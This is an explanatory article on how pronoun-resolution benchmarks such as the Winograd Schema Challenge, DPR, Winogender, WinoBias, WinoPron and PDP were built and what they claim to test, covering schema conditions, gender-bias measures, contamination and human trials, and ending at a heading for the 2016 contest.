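# How pronoun-resolution benchmarks such as WinoGrande, KnowRef and PDP were built, and what they are claimed to test

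## Pronoun resolution and Winograd schemas

Pronoun resolution is the task of deciding which person or thing a pronoun refers to. The earlier noun phrase that the pronoun refers to is its antecedent, and if a sentence contains several possibilities, they are called candidate antecedents. Programs that translate, summarise or answer questions have to resolve pronouns. Since 2011, AI researchers have built several test sets from sentences in which grammar leaves the antecedent open. The best known are the Winograd Schema Challenge, the Pronoun Disambiguation Problems (PDP), KnowRef and WinoGrande. Their makers used pronouns mainly as a way to test commonsense knowledge or reasoning. They hoped that a program could find the right antecedent only if it knew something about the world, so that a high score would be evidence of these abilities.

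Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, illustrated pronoun resolution with a sentence about Sam and Bill, who would like to take the girls to the movies, "but they didn't have any money". Readers take "they" to mean Sam and Bill. Terry Winograd, then at MIT, had written a program that conversed in English about a table of toy blocks, and he distinguished several kinds of knowledge that people use to interpret pronouns. Syntax rules out some readings: in "Arthur wants to see him", "him" cannot mean Arthur, or the speaker would have said "himself". Word meaning adds that "him" refers to someone male. Habits of discourse make the subject of the previous sentence a likelier antecedent than a phrase buried deep inside it. Knowledge of the world also helps, in this case the custom that whoever does the inviting pays.

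Winograd argued that readers use that custom to understand the movies sentence. But the sentence is a flawed test item because Sam and Bill are also its subject, so a program that always chose the subject would get it right without knowing anything about outings or money.

His better-known example avoids the flaw because it comes in two versions. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators. A council that fears violence from a group has a reason to refuse it a permit, while the group's own fear of violence would rarely be a reason. The council would also have a reason to refuse if the group advocated violence. Only the verb changes, so "choose the subject" must fail on one of the two sentences.

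This wording dates from 1972, according to Davis's online *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*. In an earlier version, in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) had the councilmen refuse "the women" a permit because "they" either feared violence or advocated revolution, and asked how a computer would translate the sentences into French. French has a masculine and a feminine "they", so a translator must decide who is meant. The 1972 version replaces the women with demonstrators, so the example no longer works in French, where *manifestants* and *conseillers* are both masculine, but its two sentences differ by only one word.

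### The conditions

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed in 2011 to collect pairs of this kind and use them as a test of machine understanding. He named them Winograd schemas. The fuller statement came a year later from Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). A Winograd schema is a pair of near-identical sentences in which changing a word or short phrase changes what the pronoun refers to. The two sentences are twins, and the word that differs is the special word. (Levesque and colleagues kept that name for one member of the pair and called its replacement the alternate word.) Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, set the requirements out as six conditions, which come to this:

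1. The twins are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun. The pronoun has to suit either noun phrase, so the candidates are two men, two women, two objects or two groups.
3. Read naturally and on their own, the twins give the pronoun opposite antecedents.
4. Selectional restrictions, meaning limits on what a word can sensibly apply to, do not settle the answer.
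5. Simple association, meaning how often a candidate and a nearby word turn up together in text, does not settle it either.
6. Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them easily, ideally without noticing any ambiguity.

Levesque and colleagues explained selectional restrictions with a pair of sentences that fails as a Winograd schema: "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", and the same sentence with "carcinogenic" in place of "pregnant". Pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic, so a program could match the special word to the right candidate without using the rest of the sentence. It could even learn the match by counting how often "pregnant" occurs near "women" in a large body of text.

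Levesque and colleagues give a subtler example of association: "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", where "fast" can be replaced with "slow". A bus can go fast, so no restriction applies, but racecars are mentioned with speed far more often than buses are. This makes the item associative, meaning that someone could answer it without understanding the sentence. They fixed it by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They also recommended randomly chosen personal names, since a word like "available" is no more associated with Paul than with George.

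Davis sometimes checked for word associations by counting web pages. In one schema, Joe's uncle still wins when the two play tennis, although "he" is 30 years older (or younger), and Davis checked whether "uncle" is associated more with "older" than with "younger". In January 2011 Google reported 14.5 million pages for "uncle older" and 9.6 million for "uncle younger", but it also reported 357 million for "older" alone and only 93 million for "younger". The share of "younger" pages that included "uncle" was more than twice the share of "older" pages that did, so Davis kept the schema. He warned that such counts are notoriously unreliable.

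The requirement that people find the answer obvious proved the hardest to meet. Levesque and colleagues described a near miss that begins "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner". Bill is plainly the winner, but it is difficult to replace "jealous" with a word that makes Frank the winner. "Pleased" fails because Frank may be pleased for Bill. They fixed the example by making Bill a longtime rival who reveals the result and having Frank feel either "vindicated" or "crushed". This works, though they worried that the vocabulary had become too rich.

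The usual answer to a Winograd schema is obvious but not logically forced. Bennett (2022), in *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1*, invented a story in which the demonstrators, not the councillors, feared violence. Dutch clog makers, on their way to a demonstration in Lagos, stop in Bolzano and ask the council there for a farming permit on behalf of some tulip growers who hope to move to Colombia. The permits are meant for farmers who can stand up to drug cartels. The clog makers let slip that they are afraid of the Nigerian police, so the councillors infer that the tulip growers are just as meek and refuse. Nothing in the original sentence excludes this. Readers reach the usual answer because they assume that the permit is for the demonstration and that the demonstration will be in the councillors' own city. Levesque and colleagues had conceded that such far-fetched readings exist,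 and asked only that they not trouble an untrained reader.

The conditions seemed easy to check at the time, but Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the three 2012 authors, later admitted that most of them are not. Anyone can see whether two sentences differ by a word, but whether word association settles an answer depends on which texts are counted, and Google's results vary with the user and the date. The border between selectional restrictions and common sense is also unclear, since knowing that pills do not get pregnant is itself knowledge of the world. And as far as Kocijan and colleagues knew, nobody had tested whether readers overlook the ambiguity.

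### Drawing one twin at random

The bans on selectional restrictions and association address clues that depend on the special word. The rest of the sentence could still reveal the answer through word order, distance, or a habit of the writer. Levesque and colleagues blocked all such clues by including only one randomly chosen twin from each schema in the test.

The standard example of a Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and its twin, which ends in "small". A program that knows nothing about trophies might always pick the noun nearest before the pronoun. It would then answer "the suitcase" for both twins, which is right only when the sentence ends in "small". Because a coin toss decides which twin the program gets, its chance of success is one half. A program that always picks the first noun has the same chance, since it is right only when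 the sentence ends in "big".

The same reasoning applies to every rule that ignores the special word, however elaborate. Without that word the twins are identical, so the rule must choose the same candidate for both. Since the correct answers are opposite, the rule is right on exactly one twin, and has a ½ probability of being right on a twin drawn at random. On a test of *n* schemas it would average *n*/2 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. Levesque and colleagues suggested 50 questions, which they judged enough to rule out guessing. On such a test the rule would average 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and would get at least 35 right roughly once in 300 attempts.

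This works only if both twins exist and the choice between them is random. In the library format that Levesque and colleagues used, the first-mentioned party is always the correct answer when the special word fills the gap, and the second-mentioned party is correct when the alternate word does. If an examiner always used the special word, a program that always picked the first-mentioned party would get a perfect score. Putting both twins into the test would limit that program to half marks overall without any random choice, but a program that matched up the pairs could then take the answer it was more confident about and reverse it for the other twin.

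A single sentence without a twin has no such guarantee. Levesque and colleagues pointed to studies showing that an ambiguous pronoun in naturally occurring text refers more often to the subject of the preceding sentence than to its object. A test made of sentences from existing text can therefore reward choosing the subject, unless its makers balance the answers. This was one reason Levesque and colleagues preferred invented examples.

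The draw also doesn't help against a cue that changes when the special word changes. Davis noted a possible case in his own collection, where Susan knows that Ann's son has been in a car accident, "so" or "because" she told her about it. The special word here is the connective, and psycholinguists have found that connectives affect how people interpret a pronoun before they see the rest of the clause. After "Sally frightened Mary because she", people take "she" to be Sally, but after "Sally frightened Mary, so she", they take it to be Mary. If the connective had a similar effect after a verb like "knew", a program could beat chance on the schema using a table of verbs and connectives. Davis had no reason to think that it did, but he agreed that the schema would be invalid if so.

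### What Levesque claimed

Levesque offered the schemas as a replacement for the Turing test, which a machine passes if an interrogator, after a typed conversation, cannot tell it from a person. He and his colleagues objected that the machine has to deceive, inventing a height and a family to answer ordinary questions about itself. They also objected that free conversation leaves room for evasion. In the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the test with five-minute conversations, programs got by on jokes, wordplay and canned small talk. And two judges may disagree about the same transcript. A schema question allows no evasion and needs no expert to mark it, and an adult could finish 50 of them in about 25 minutes. To pass, a program would have to come close to the human score, which Levesque and his colleagues presumed to be near 100%.

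Levesque and colleagues also argued that a right answer is evidence of thinking, because people can resolve the councilmen pair only by using background knowledge that the sentence does not contain, and using such knowledge is what we ordinarily call thinking. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz made the same case in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, with an example in which a customer walks into a bank and stabs a teller, after which "he" goes straight to the emergency room or to the police station. The emergency-room version requires knowing that stabbing wounds people and that the wounded need treatment. The police-station version requires knowing that stabbing is a crime and that the police take suspects in for questioning. Each version requires combining several facts, whereas the pills pair requires only one.

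The strongest claim was that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense we reserve for people. Levesque and colleagues preferred a weaker version, that such a system shows behaviour that we would say requires thought in people. Both versions infer how a machine must find the answer from how people find it. Levesque and colleagues defended this inference by calling it "wildly implausible" that a statistical property of "feared" and "advocated" could flip the answer. By 2022, Kocijan and colleagues had given up the conclusion about thought.

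The 2012 paper was already ambivalent about methods. It described systems that store knowledge explicitly and reason over it as the likely route to success. It said "so be it" if statistical learning from large bodies of text worked better, but also that relying on statistics alone would go against the spirit of the test. A score doesn't show which kind of system produced it, so the test depended on how its sentences were constructed.

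Good schemas were slow to write, even for experts, and other dataset builders got their sentences from other sources. Rahman and Ng (2012) had undergraduates write the pairs for their *Definite Pronoun Resolution Dataset*. Morgenstern and colleagues used books and news for the first round of a 2016 contest. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz give the number of questions in that round on their web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. KnowRef's sentences come from the web, while WinoGrande returns to paired sentences, written by paid crowd workers.

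| Set | Year | Source of sentences | Size | What its makers say it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2011 | Researchers wrote them by hand | 150 schemas; 285 single sentences in the machine-readable version | Understanding that draws on commonsense knowledge, as a replacement for the Turing test |
| Definite Pronoun Resolution Dataset | 2012 | 30 undergraduates wrote them | 943 pairs | Difficult pronouns that existing pronoun-resolution programs get wrong |
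| PDP | 2016 | Books, essays and news, often with small edits | 60 questions in the 2016 contest | The same commonsense knowledge, in text from the wild |
| KnowRef | 2019 | Web text, with the names replaced | More than 8,000 passages | Resolution from context and knowledge, without gender or number cues |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | Crowd workers wrote pairs; an algorithm then filtered them | About 44,000 sentences | Commonsense reasoning, with fewer accidental giveaways in the data |

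## Schemas written by hand by experts and students, and from templates

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of the original Winograd schemas in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, report that he could rely on finishing three schemas an hour, "rarely fewer, almost never more". He contributed 89 schemas that year. In the autumn of 2015 he wrote 60 more for a planned contest, somewhat more slowly, and never published them. The 2012 paper on the challenge did not describe this work because he and his co-authors thought that writing schemas was easy. They had expected to write many, even with a small vocabulary, including whole sets that tested particular areas of common sense.

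Other people wrote the rest of the schemas. Levesque contributed 18, including the one about the trophy and the suitcase. The linguist Ray Jackendoff wrote four, and David Bender later added about twenty. An early online version of *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* had 114 schemas, and the current one has 150. Davis labels some of them schemas only "in the broad sense". In one of these, the police leave a house and go into the garage, "where" or "after" they found the murder weapon. The question is where they found it, so the ambiguity is not in a pronoun.

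Researchers mostly use a machine-readable file of Winograd schemas, which leaves out those that do not fit a stricter format and is counted in single sentences. Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues report in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) that the file had 273 sentences (WSC273) until its editors added 12 more (WSC285). Many papers still report results on the first 273 sentences, which keeps their scores comparable with older ones. The editors no longer change the longer list.

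### Why writing is slow

A schema writer needs one sentence frame that reads naturally with two opposite answers. This is difficult in English because readers' habits of pronoun use can override what makes sense. The trophy schema works with "because it is too small", where "it" is the suitcase. But if the reason is "because the trophy is an awkward shape and it is too small", readers no longer take "it" to be the suitcase.

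The order in which a text mentions people matters as well. A writer can say that Ann has no children, then that Barbara has two sons, and continue with "Her children are in elementary school". If Barbara comes first, readers take "her" to mean Ann and are puzzled by the contradiction. Even Winograd's own example stops working if its first clause changes to "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council", because readers then tend to think that the demonstrators feared violence, although the facts are the same.

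Davis keeps a list at NYU called *Failed examples of Winograd Schemas*. One schema on it begins "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite", and ends in either "foolish" or "worthless". Readers easily see that the mistakes are foolish and the books are worthless. But a program could find the answer by counting phrases, because "foolish mistake" is a common phrase and "foolish book" is not. Davis and his colleagues could not repair the schema. The special word has to suit mistakes well enough to sound natural, and such words tend to be ones that people often use about mistakes. Personal names avoid this problem, but using only names rules out schemas about things like books and mistakes.

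The second attempt came from an article in the *Times Literary Supplement*. In 2009 the novelist Jim Powell found letters by George Meredith, a nineteenth-century novelist, "to his great-great-grandmother Susan Mary Neill". Here "his" must refer to Powell, because people hardly ever have the chance to write to their own great-great-grandmothers. If "friend" replaces "great-great-grandmother", "his" refers to Meredith, because a friend of someone alive in 2009 could hardly have received letters from him. The two versions have opposite answers, and neither answer depends on an obvious association between words.

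The schema failed because Davis misread the original sentence. He took the great-great-grandmother to be Meredith's, and realised only later in the article that this was close to impossible. He suspects that he was influenced more by the expectation that people write to their own relatives than by the knowledge that few people have a living great-great-grandmother. The requirement that readers find the answer obvious therefore excluded a sentence that needs more reasoning than most schemas.

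Other attempts failed on smaller points. Davis wanted a schema about scientists who study three species of fish that were not "known" until recently, but found no second word that would apply to scientists and not be absurd for fish. The published collection has a similar schema in which the fish "appeared", or the scientists "began", two years ago. Another item, which was in the collection for a while, said that someone had brought a flower pot out to the garage and that "it" was full of either dirt or tools. Several readers found the version with tools confusing, since a flower pot full of tools is not much stranger than a garage full of them.

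The French and Portuguese translators had to change some of the schemas' content so that grammatical gender would not reveal the answer. The Portuguese team also dropped eight sentences that it could not translate suitably.

### What the collection leaves out

Davis and his colleagues tried to cover many kinds of knowledge, and their schemas involve containers, stacking, lines of sight, gratitude and embarrassment. But it was hard to choose an area of common sense first and then write schemas for it, so the coverage depends on which ideas happened to work. Only one schema, written by Morgenstern, is about what people believe about other people's beliefs: "Carol believed that Rebecca suspected that she had stolen the watch", with "regretted" as the alternative to "suspected". People usually suspect others and regret what they did themselves, so "she" refers to Carol in the first version and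 Rebecca in the second. Kocijan and colleagues also found no schemas on ethical choices, such as how to share scarce goods, and almost none on crafts or farming.

Winograd schemas may be unable to test some kinds of knowledge. In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis (2015) reported that schemas about big and small or high and low were easy to write, but that he had found it impossible to write one that needs a sophisticated understanding of shape. The format also excludes pronouns whose antecedent never appears in the text, such as "they" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home". Adding more schemas would solve neither problem, so both are separate from the dispute over whether 273 sentences are enough to measure accuracy.

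Davis could not rule out that the supply of schemas is finite, apart from trivial variations. If it is, someone could list them all and program an answer to each. He thought it unlikely that anyone would try, because the work would be long and the result worthless. As a safeguard, he suggested a test with equal numbers of schema sentences and difficult pronouns from existing text. A program using a trick that worked only on schemas would get full marks on one half and about half marks on the other by guessing. Its total would be about 75%, below his proposed pass mark of about 85%.

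### Pairs written by students

Using more writers and looser rules produces more sentences faster. Rahman and Ng (2012), in *Resolving Complex Cases of Definite Pronouns*, asked 30 undergraduates to write sentence pairs and had another student check each pair. The paper reports 941 acceptable pairs, but the released version, the *Definite Pronoun Resolution Dataset* (DPR), has 943. These make 1,886 problems, with 1,322 for training and 564 for testing.

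Each sentence has two clauses joined by a connective such as "because". The first clause contains the candidates and the second contains the pronoun. The pronoun has to fit both candidates in gender, number and kind. The twin sentences need to match only up to the connective, so their endings can be entirely different. For instance, "Ed shouted at Tim because he" ends in "crashed the car" or "was angry".

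However, Rahman and Ng did not require the answer to depend on knowledge missing from the sentence, and they did not exclude sentences that word associations could solve. One of their examples is "Lions eat zebras because they are predators". A person can answer it from knowing how lions live, but a program only needs to find that "lions are predators" is a more common phrase than "zebras are predators". Levesque and colleagues had rejected the racecar and school bus example for the same reason.

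Rahman and Ng's program used this weakness. It compared Google's page counts for such phrases and chose a candidate only if its count was at least 20% higher. A version trained on these counts alone chose an answer for about 40% of the test problems and was right on 82% of those. The full program, which combined the counts with seven other sources of information, reached 73%. Stanford's pronoun-resolution program, a leading one at the time, reached 55% when half of the problems it left undecided were counted as correct.

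The paper quotes Levesque's claim that a machine able to resolve such pronouns is very probably thinking, and presents progress on this task as a step towards machines that understand language. But Levesque's claim was about sentences that require outside knowledge, and DPR drops that requirement. Its scores show only whether a program can resolve pronouns that the usual rules of grammar and word order can't.

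Davis borrowed three of the students' pairs for his own collection and altered two of them. In one, Medvedev will cede the presidency to Putin because "he" is more (or less) popular. Davis changed the names to Kirilov and Shatov because a program could have looked up which politician was more popular. In the other, Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although "she" was open, or although "she" should have. Grammar alone shows that "she" is Emma in the second version, so Davis rewrote it.

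The borrowing also went the other way, since DPR includes Winograd's councilmen pair. Kocijan and colleagues noted in their 2020 review that six of DPR's training sentences closely match sentences in WSC273, and they advise researchers to remove the six before training a program on DPR and testing it on the original collection. The borrowing in both directions probably explains the overlap.

### Templates that vary the pronoun's gender

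In 2018 two groups independently used the same sentence form to test whether programs resolve "he" and "she" differently, rather than to test common sense. They changed the pronoun's gender instead of a special word that flips the answer. This should not affect the answer, so any change in a program's answer is evidence of bias.

In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) wrote 120 sentence templates called Winogender schemas, two for each of 60 occupations. (Coreference resolution is the wider task of finding all the phrases in a text that refer to the same thing.) In one pair, "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she" ends with either "knew it was too late" or "was already dead". "She" is the paramedic in the first sentence and the passenger in the second. Each template can use "she", "he" or "they", and the other person,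 here the passenger, can be replaced with "someone", which gives 60 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 720 sentences.

To check the answers, Rudinger and colleagues showed every sentence to ten online workers. Of the 7,200 responses, 94.9% agreed with the intended answer, and most workers chose a different answer on only two sentences, both with "they". Agreement was 86.5% on sentences from the Winograd collection included in the same task. Rudinger and colleagues wanted sentences that people find clear, rather than difficult ones, so that wrong answers could be attributed to the program.

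For each occupation, they took the percentage of female pronouns that a program linked to the occupation and subtracted the percentage of male pronouns. The result runs from −100, when the program links every male pronoun and no female ones to the occupation, to 100, when it does the reverse. A program without errors scores 0, but so does one that links every pronoun to the occupation, so the score measures unequal treatment rather than mistakes in general.

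Rudinger and colleagues tested three existing programs. Switching between "he" and "she" changed the answer in 68% of sentence pairs for a program built on handwritten rules, 28% for a statistical one and 13% for a neural network. The programs' preferences tended to follow the real gender balance of occupations and to exaggerate it. Women were 38.5% of managers in US employment statistics, but only about 5% of mentions of managers were female in a list of word counts that the programs used, and the programs never matched a female pronoun to a manager. Because a program must choose one antecedent each time, a moderate imbalance in its data can become a total one in its output.

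The other set, WinoBias, comes from a 2018 paper by Zhao, Wang and colleagues with the same main title, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. It has 3,160 sentences of two types, each mentioning two occupations from a list of 40. The pronoun in a Type 1 sentence can be resolved only from the circumstances, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". Grammar is enough to resolve a Type 2 sentence such as "The accountant met the janitor and wished her well", where "her" cannot be the accountant because that would require "herself".

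The bias measure depends on the actual shares of men and women in each job. In the US figures that Zhao and colleagues used, 20% of developers were women, so a sentence whose pronoun refers to the developer is pro-stereotypical with "he" and anti-stereotypical with "she". The set is split evenly between the two kinds, and the bias is the difference between a program's F1 scores on them. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the program's links that are correct with the share of the correct links that it finds.

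Across both sentence types, the three programs scored an average of 21.1 points higher when the answer fitted the stereotype than when it did not. Both reviews by Kocijan and colleagues give 21.1 as the largest gap, but the individual gaps ranged from 10.6 to 39.2. A rule-based program had the largest gap, scoring 76.7 against 37.5 on Type 1 sentences.

Zhao and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. More than 80% of the people referred to by "he" or "she" were male in OntoNotes, the collection of annotated texts used to train two of the programs. The researchers added a copy of OntoNotes with the genders swapped, replaced names with neutral codes and corrected the word data the programs used. For the neural program, the Type 1 gap fell from 26.6 points to 1.1, while its score on ordinary text fell only from 67.7 to 66.3. Its average on Type 1 sentences barely changed, because the anti-stereotypical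 score rose by about 13 points and the pro-stereotypical score fell by about 12, so much of its earlier success on the pro-stereotypical sentences had come from the stereotype.

These gaps come from sentences designed to offer few other clues. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes text, the neural program's score dropped by only half a point. Both groups warned that a program can pass both sets and still be biased in ways the sets don't cover.

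### WinoPron and tests on later models

Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024), in *WinoPron*, found several faults in the Winogender templates. Some of the pairs were not parallel. In one template a counselor tells a patient about a duty to report certain issues, and in its twin the patient tells the counselor about a history of substance abuse. The speaker is the correct answer both times, so a program that always picks the first person mentioned gets both right, which twins are supposed to prevent. The pronoun forms were also unevenly distributed, with 89 of the 120 templates using forms like "he", 27 using forms like "his" and only four using forms like "him". In addition, 17% of the templates needed rewording to work with singular "they", because "he was" becomes "they were".

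WinoPron has 360 templates, 120 for each grammatical form. It adds the newer pronoun "xe" to the original three, which makes 1,440 sentences. A program checked that paired templates are identical up to the pronoun. All nine systems that Gautam and colleagues tested scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by an average of 10 F1 points. The two best, large versions of Google's FLAN-T5 language model, fell from about 97 to 89.

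Every system did worst on forms like "him". FLAN-T5-xl was right on 94.3% of sentences with forms like "he" and 81.9% of those with forms like "him". Gautam and colleagues suggest this is partly because "him" is about half as common as "he" or "his" in large collections of training text. FLAN-T5-xl resolved only 55.3% of templates correctly with all four pronouns, although the choice of pronoun should make no difference.

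They also changed the measure of bias. Their method considers only template pairs that a system resolves correctly with at least one pronoun, and counts bias when the system fails on the same pair with another pronoun. This separates bias from inability to do the task. By this measure, SpanBERT-base, a smaller language model, linked "them" to managers too readily and "their" not readily enough. Averaging over all forms of a pronoun could hide both errors.

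Gautam and colleagues call WinoPron "inappropriate" as a test of reasoning because they did not exclude word associations. To guard against contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, they did not release the sentences as plain text. They also ask readers to be careful with results from models trained on data from after August 2024. WinoBias has been public since 2018, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) raises the concern that modern models may have seen it in training. If so, a small gap on WinoBias could be a result of models memorizing the sentences.

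More recent studies have used the same sentences to measure other things. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measures calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, in open models including Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. On WinoBias, Falcon3-7B and GPT-J-6B treated male and female pronouns most evenly. On Winogender, however, Falcon3-7B had a marked gap between the two genders, and GPT-J-6B made larger errors with female pronouns.

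Other work has the model choose the pronoun instead of its antecedent. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) deletes the pronoun from WinoBias sentences and compares the probabilities of the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical choices. This measures what a model expects, not whether it can find an antecedent, so its gaps cannot be compared with the 21.1-point gap from 2018. Such probabilities are also unstable. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) has models choose a masculine or feminine pronoun for a blank in WinoPron templates. Adding a sentence with a gendered pronoun in front shifted the probabilities in every model tested.

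## PDP: sentences adapted from published books

Levesque originally meant the Winograd Schema Challenge to take place only once. In July 2014, however, the speech-software company Nuance Communications offered to sponsor a competition with cash prizes, which would probably run every year or two. Davis, Leora Morgenstern and Nuance's Charles Ortiz organised it. They planned to publish the questions after each round, so every contest would need new ones, and Morgenstern and colleagues decided that writing so many schemas by hand would be "too burdensome".

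They therefore split the contest into two rounds and kept the schemas for the second. The first round would use Pronoun Disambiguation Problems (PDPs), short passages, mostly from published books and articles, in which a pronoun has two or more candidate antecedents. Only programs that did well on these would see the schemas, so a contest with only weak entrants would not use any up.

The organisers then noticed two other advantages. Ambiguous pronouns are common in novels, biographies and essays, whereas a sceptic could call Winograd schemas irrelevant to ordinary text because their sentences are invented. Texts by many authors would also draw on kinds of common sense that a few schema writers might never think of. Kocijan and colleagues later gave an example from the children's novel *All-of-a-Kind Family*. Mama sits down beside Sarah, and "Gently she stroked her hair and let the child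 weep". The reader has to know something about how parents comfort children, which no collection of schemas covered in 2022. It is also hard to think of a small change that would make "she" refer to Sarah.

### A corpus from children's books

Davis and Xiaoman Pan, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, made a large collection for the qualifying round. For *A Corpus of Challenging Pronoun Disambiguation Problems, Adapted from Children's Books* (2015), they started from 178 books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright works. About a third were adventure stories by the Victorian novelist R. M. Ballantyne. The rest included children's histories, the Bobbsey Twins series and Horatio Alger's tales of poor boys who get rich.

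A program collected the first 5,000 sentences it found in the books that had at most 20 words and two noun phrases before a third-person pronoun. Davis and Pan did the rest by hand, first discarding about four-fifths of the sentences. The software that marked noun phrases had made mistakes, such as treating "colour" and "honour" as pronouns, apparently because they end in "our". In many other sentences, the pronoun agreed with only one of the noun phrases in gender and number, so those alone showed what it referred to.

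About 1,000 sentences remained, and many of them made little sense alone. Davis and Pan looked these up in the books and added earlier sentences where a reader needed them, or where the extra text raised another interesting pronoun problem. They also dropped sentences that were ambiguous even for people or had an antecedent too far back in the book. They dropped others that repeated a phrase whose pronoun always resolves the same way, such as "shook his head", where "his" refers to the person doing the shaking. Much of the source material was racist or sexist, and they left out passages they could not repair.

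Finally, Davis and Pan edited the sentences, mostly to help human readers but sometimes to make a problem harder for programs. They changed the gender of nouns and pronouns to create more candidate referents. They replaced "she", which the old books use for ships and countries, with "it". They also replaced obsolete words and unusual names such as "Mun Bun", cut irrelevant phrases, and rewrote sentences they found too badly written to understand or tolerate.

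The finished corpus has 403 problems in 334 texts of one to four sentences. Most texts have one ambiguous pronoun, but one text has nine. In a typical problem, Bulgaria "had to give up much of the territory it had conquered", and "it" could refer to Bulgaria or the territory. Territory can't conquer anything, so a selectional restriction gives the answer. Davis and Pan allowed such problems because they wanted contestants to show that they had mastered selectional restrictions before they reached the schemas, where these would not help.

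Of the 403 problems, 310 have two candidates and the others have between three and seven, so random guessing would get 45% right on average. Always choosing the second-nearest candidate before the pronoun gets 206 right (51%), while always choosing the nearest gets only 143 (35%). Davis and Pan put the success of the nearest-candidate rule in ordinary text much higher, at about 85%. They thought the difference arose at least partly because they had excluded every passage with only one candidate, where the nearest candidate is automatically correct. They warned that their figures describe only this corpus, not English in general.

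### The samples and the contest problems

The organisers collected a smaller set with more care. They wanted passages that are slightly challenging but that a reader can resolve with common sense. Kocijan and colleagues give an example that would be too easy, from Maud Hart Lovelace's *Carney's House Party*, where Carney begins to think about "her reunion with Bonnie". They consider a passage from *Little Women* suitable. Mrs. March gives "the mother" tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby "as tenderly as if it had been her own". The last phrase implies that "she" is not the baby's mother, so "she" must be Mrs. March.

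Before the contest, the organisers published 62 sample problems with answers. Commonsense Reasoning's *Pronoun Disambiguation Problems*, a web page that Morgenstern's group maintains, names the sources as a Nancy Drew mystery, *The Story of Babar* and *Black Beauty*. The 60 contest problems came from other books, including Laura Ingalls Wilder's *Little Town on the Prairie* and P. G. Wodehouse's *Carry On, Jeeves*. The page describes four kinds of editing:

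- summarising several paragraphs of background in one sentence;
- clarifying or simplifying the wording;
- changing the gender or number of nouns and pronouns to make them ambiguous;
- renaming the characters, for the contest problems only, so that human readers in a trial would not recognise the books.

In one sample, the speaker wonders whether Peter caused the captain's illness and suggests that "he bribed the cook to put something in his food". The passage gives two problems. In the first, the pronoun is "he" in "he bribed the cook", the candidates are Peter and the captain, and the answer is Peter. In the second, the pronoun is "his" in "his food", and the cook is added as a third candidate. The answer is the captain, because he fell ill and something put in his food could have caused it.

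The samples were less polished than a finished test. The 62 problems come from only 24 passages, and two of the passages have seven problems each, so a program that misunderstood one of them could lose many marks. One problem has no answer and another has no list of candidates. In a note on a third, the organisers admit that two answers are arguably possible and promise that the contest will have no such questions. They also made a mistake in explaining one example, in which Tom hands over some blueprints and walks off while his companion spreads them out "on his knee". Morgenstern and colleagues gave the answer as Tom, but their own reasons, that people spread papers on their own knees and that a man who is walking has no lap, support the companion.

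Papers give different sizes for PDP. A 2020 review by Kocijan and colleagues counts 122 problems, made up of the 60 contest problems and the 62 samples. *Mind the GAP* (2018) counts only the 60. *WinoGrande* (2019) and *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada and Cheung, 2024) both give 80, which matches neither list nor their sum. Two scores on "PDP" may therefore come from different sets of questions.

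The Winograd section of SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of language tests, also includes PDP problems, rewritten as true-or-false questions. The copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face contains a *Black Beauty* passage from the samples, about a boy called Bill who pulls the wings off flies. Testing a program on the samples after training it on SuperGLUE therefore partly tests its memory.

### A trial with human readers

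*Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) describes how the organisers then tested their material on people. They prepared 108 PDPs from 66 texts, along with 89 unpublished Winograd schemas. The PDPs had up to five candidates each, and guessing would give a score of 44%. The organisers recruited 21 participants, seven of them native speakers of English, through mailing lists at New York University's computer science department. Participants read the questions on paper and chose the most plausible candidate, but could also mark a question as genuinely ambiguous.

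Nineteen of the participants answered the PDPs. On average they gave the intended answer 90.9% of the time, with individual scores from 76% to 100%. Native speakers averaged 95% and the others 88%, but the gap disappeared when the researchers left out three people with low scores. All 19 chose the intended answer on 42 of the 108 problems, and at least 12 did on each of the others.

For the contest, the organisers picked 60 problems with high agreement, though not simply the top 60, because they also wanted no more than three questions about any one text. All 19 readers had agreed with the intended answer on 33 of them, and at least 16 had agreed on each of the others. Agreement across the 60 was 96.75%, but Davis and colleagues pointed out that this isn't a sound estimate of human performance, because they had chosen problems that these readers did well on. A new group would probably score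 somewhat lower.

The readers were not typical either. Most were computer science students, whom Davis and colleagues described as presumably bright and good at tests, and two-thirds were not native speakers. The researchers concluded only that 90%, the score the rules required for reaching the second round, was a conservative threshold for "near human" performance in this contest.

### The 2016 contest

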